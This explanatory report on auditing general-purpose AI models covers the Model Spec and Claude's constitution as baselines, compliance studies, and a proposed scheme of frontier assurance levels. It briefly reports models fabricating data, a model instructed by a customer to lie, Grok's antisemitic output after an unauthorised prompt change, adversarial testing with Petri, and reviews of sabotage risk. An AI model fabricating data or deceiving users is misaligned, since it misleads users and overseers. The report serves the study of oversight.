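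The paper proposes the three layers but reports no trial of them. It also leaves open who should do the audits and how to make sure that anyone acts on the findings. The possible auditors it lists include firms paid by the developer, a government agency, an industry body and a non-profit.

### Developers' documents as baselines

An auditor of a general-purpose model also needs a baseline that covers more than one use. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models could serve as baselines. Both are far more detailed than a list of principles.

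OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the values that now organise the document:

- Faithfulness to human intent: the model understands what matters to people and helps them pursue it.
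- Harm minimisation: it respects firm safety limits and considers the foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- Honesty and transparency: it is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Human agency: it strengthens people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- Care: it attends to the circumstances of those affected, follows social and professional norms, and does reliable work.

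Several of these resemble the five principles of Floridi and Cowls. Harm minimisation is close to non-maleficence, and human agency is close to autonomy. None of the five headings corresponds to justice, although the detailed guidance under them can cover unfair treatment.

The Model Spec also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that nobody outside OpenAI can override the spec's hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, but that developers and users can change many defaults. A model should normally avoid abusing the user, but it may insult someone who asks for a comic roast. Whether a reply complies with the spec can therefore depend on the instructions the model received, so an auditor has to know what they were.

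According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's 2022 constitution had fewer than 350 words. The current one has about 30,000. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic mostly prefers trying to give the model good values and the wisdom to apply them over setting clear rules. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the highest stakes, and acknowledges that rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. An auditor can easily check whether a model broke an absolute prohibition, but two careful auditors may disagree about whether it showed good judgement.

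These baselines share the weakness of any principles that the audited company wrote itself. Pourdavood, in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that models may reflect the cultural perspectives of the particular groups who write their constitutions. An auditor would need the most help with difficult cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in those cases.

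The Model Spec is also partly a target. It usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models, and OpenAI said in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect it. A violation may therefore mean that OpenAI has more work to do, rather than that it misled anyone.

### Testing models against these documents

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets a deliberately modest standard, which is that a developer's model should at least follow the developer's own document when another copy of that model does the grading. The researchers split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then generated test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, 2,360 in all, after manually checking a small sample. They chose prompts that would produce a range of compliant and non-compliant answers, so the scores don't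 estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

The researchers tested 16 models from six developers. When each developer's model judged itself, Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The baseline for Anthropic was its 2023 constitution, and the baseline for Google was a 2022 set of rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, so the three companies were measured against different standards.

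One of the low scores was misleading. Under OpenAI's document, models should try to prevent imminent harm. They should also avoid advice that could injure someone if followed badly, and offer only a disclaimer and general guidance. When asked about an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR. The judges marked this as a violation, although CPR could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the document's narrow wording instead of its intent. A human auditor reading the transcripts would probably have faulted the document, not the models.

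*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a tougher test. The researchers divided Anthropic's newer constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each document, they tested seven models, using Petri to try to provoke violations in long conversations. They used a second method to search for simpler failures that Petri had missed. They then checked suspicious transcripts against the document and compared their findings with the developer's published report on the model.

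On this test, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for the later Sonnet 4.6. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that Claude still occasionally used fabricated data. Some failures came from conflicts between rules. For example, when a customer instructs a model to lie, it must either be dishonest or disobey.

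The comparison between generations is informative because the testers used the same method on both models. It does not show what caused the improvement, since newer models differ in many ways besides their training on the constitution. Outsiders ran the test, but they used Petri, which is Anthropic's own software and could miss the same kinds of failure that Anthropic misses.

OpenAI's own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), used 596 prompts to measure compliance with 225 points of the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for the older GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so its top score deserves some caution. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts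 were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model, so these rates are not comparable with Petri's.

One of OpenAI's examples shows that passing may have little to do with ethics. A business has told the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three love poems to choose from. The model passes only if it replies with a single haiku. Similarly, the language model at the hiring company might comply with its document by listing every career gap, because the vendor told it to. The auditor would learn that the model follows instructions, but not whether those instructions were fair to carers.

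In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan adds that even an accurate score can be hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether 98% is meaningfully safer than 95%. He wants developers to report results for each behaviour, monitor models after release, and explain who is responsible for compliance. In July 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its standing instructions. Testing Grok before the change would not have predicted these comments, but reviewing who could edit the instructions might have exposed the risk. Chan worries that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to write vaguer documents.

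He suggests that firms building products might also write specifications. This could help the hiring company more than anything OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, because its vendor could state how the tool should treat career gaps, and an auditor could test whether the tool complies.

### The frontier AI auditing proposal

Chan left open how third parties could assure the public that a model follows its document. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues answered a related question by proposing how outsiders could check a developer's claims about safety and security. Their proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have a stake in the practice as well as expertise in it.

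They want auditors to examine four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a system that deletes critical files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI or the encouragement of self-harm.

The auditor would judge the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer's public chatbot might be well controlled while its staff use a riskier internal version. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat might still cause harm once somebody connects it to other software. This warning extends the 2021 argument against examining parts in isolation to companies with many models.

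They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit could have detected.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Internal documents, staff interviews, some of the model's inner workings | Careless practice, and gaps between policy and conduct in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
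| 3: high | Several years | All models, relevant records and staff | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels technically infeasible.

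Auditors might work on the developer's premises or use its devices to protect trade secrets, much as advisers do before a company merger. They should be able to test versions of a model without its safeguards, to learn what could happen if those safeguards failed. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

Brundage and colleagues look to financial auditing for both good practices and failures to avoid. Outside auditors can review very sensitive information, and common standards make different companies comparable. But the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the auditor had a lot to lose by displeasing its client. The public also tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance.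 Brundage and colleagues therefore propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

These safeguards go further than those in most ethics-based procedures. Stating a level of assurance would be useful in any audit, because the hiring company's customers or applicants could then tell whether an auditor had tested a model or only read about it.

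### What happens to fairness, privacy and autonomy?

Fairness is not one of the four categories. The proposal mentions biased outputs only in its glossary, as an example of unintended behaviour serious enough to risk large-scale harm. Privacy comes under information security, so an auditor would check whether someone could steal or extract personal data, but not necessarily whether the developer should have collected it. The proposal covers autonomy indirectly, through emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues leave out the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI, but they don't object to others auditing for it.

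One reason for this focus is that a stolen model or a biological attack could hurt a huge number of people at once. Another is that experts in these risks may know little about employment discrimination. The proposal also excludes companies that only use or build on someone else's model, and it leaves particular uses to other assessments.

Auditors can miss small harms that add up across those uses. If 1,000 employers use the same language model and each wrongly rejects 20 carers a year, that is 20,000 people. But an auditor at any one employer might see too few carers to notice a pattern, and an auditor at the developer might consider each rejection too minor to examine. In the three-layered approach, application auditors would send their results to the developer, which could add them up. Under the frontier proposal, auditors would consider users' complaints and outside criticism, which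 could also reveal the pattern, but only if carers knew that software had rejected them.

### The audits that had taken place

Outside assessment of the leading developers was still limited at the end of 2025, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it and concluded that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and they usually tested a model once instead of following it through later updates. Developers took part voluntarily and did not always name the evaluators.

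Some outside reviews went deeper. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then corrected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at level 1. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. The tests before release are good evidence that outside scrutiny can lead developers to change a model, at least for the dangers the testers looked for.

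The Petri study, made public in 2026, added an outside check against a developer's full statement of values. But it examined the models' replies, not the decisions of the people who built them. The White House deadline for hiring external safety auditors is a few weeks away.

### Joined or separate?

In principle, one audit could cover both ethics and safety. Verma and colleagues include ethics, fairness and security among the things AI audits assess, and the Model Spec and Claude's constitution contain guidance on both ethics and safety. Tests against these documents already combine the two to some extent, since the same auditor can check a model for dishonesty and for dangerous advice. Brundage and colleagues also built on earlier work on layered audits.

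The field is mostly adding another kind of audit for general-purpose models. The best-known evaluators of frontier models concentrate on particular dangers, while auditors of hiring tools calculate impact ratios. Neither group routinely receives the other's findings. An expert in biological weapons doesn't need to calculate selection rates, but the company that buys the model needs to know which questions nobody has examined.

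A frontier audit could help with this, with little extra work, if its public summary listed the uses and groups that the auditor had not tested. The hiring company's auditor might then learn that the developer guarded its model well and that the model refused to help with cyberattacks, but that nobody had checked how it described people with career gaps. The hiring company's auditor would still have to run the matched applications, using the prompt that the vendor's tool sends.
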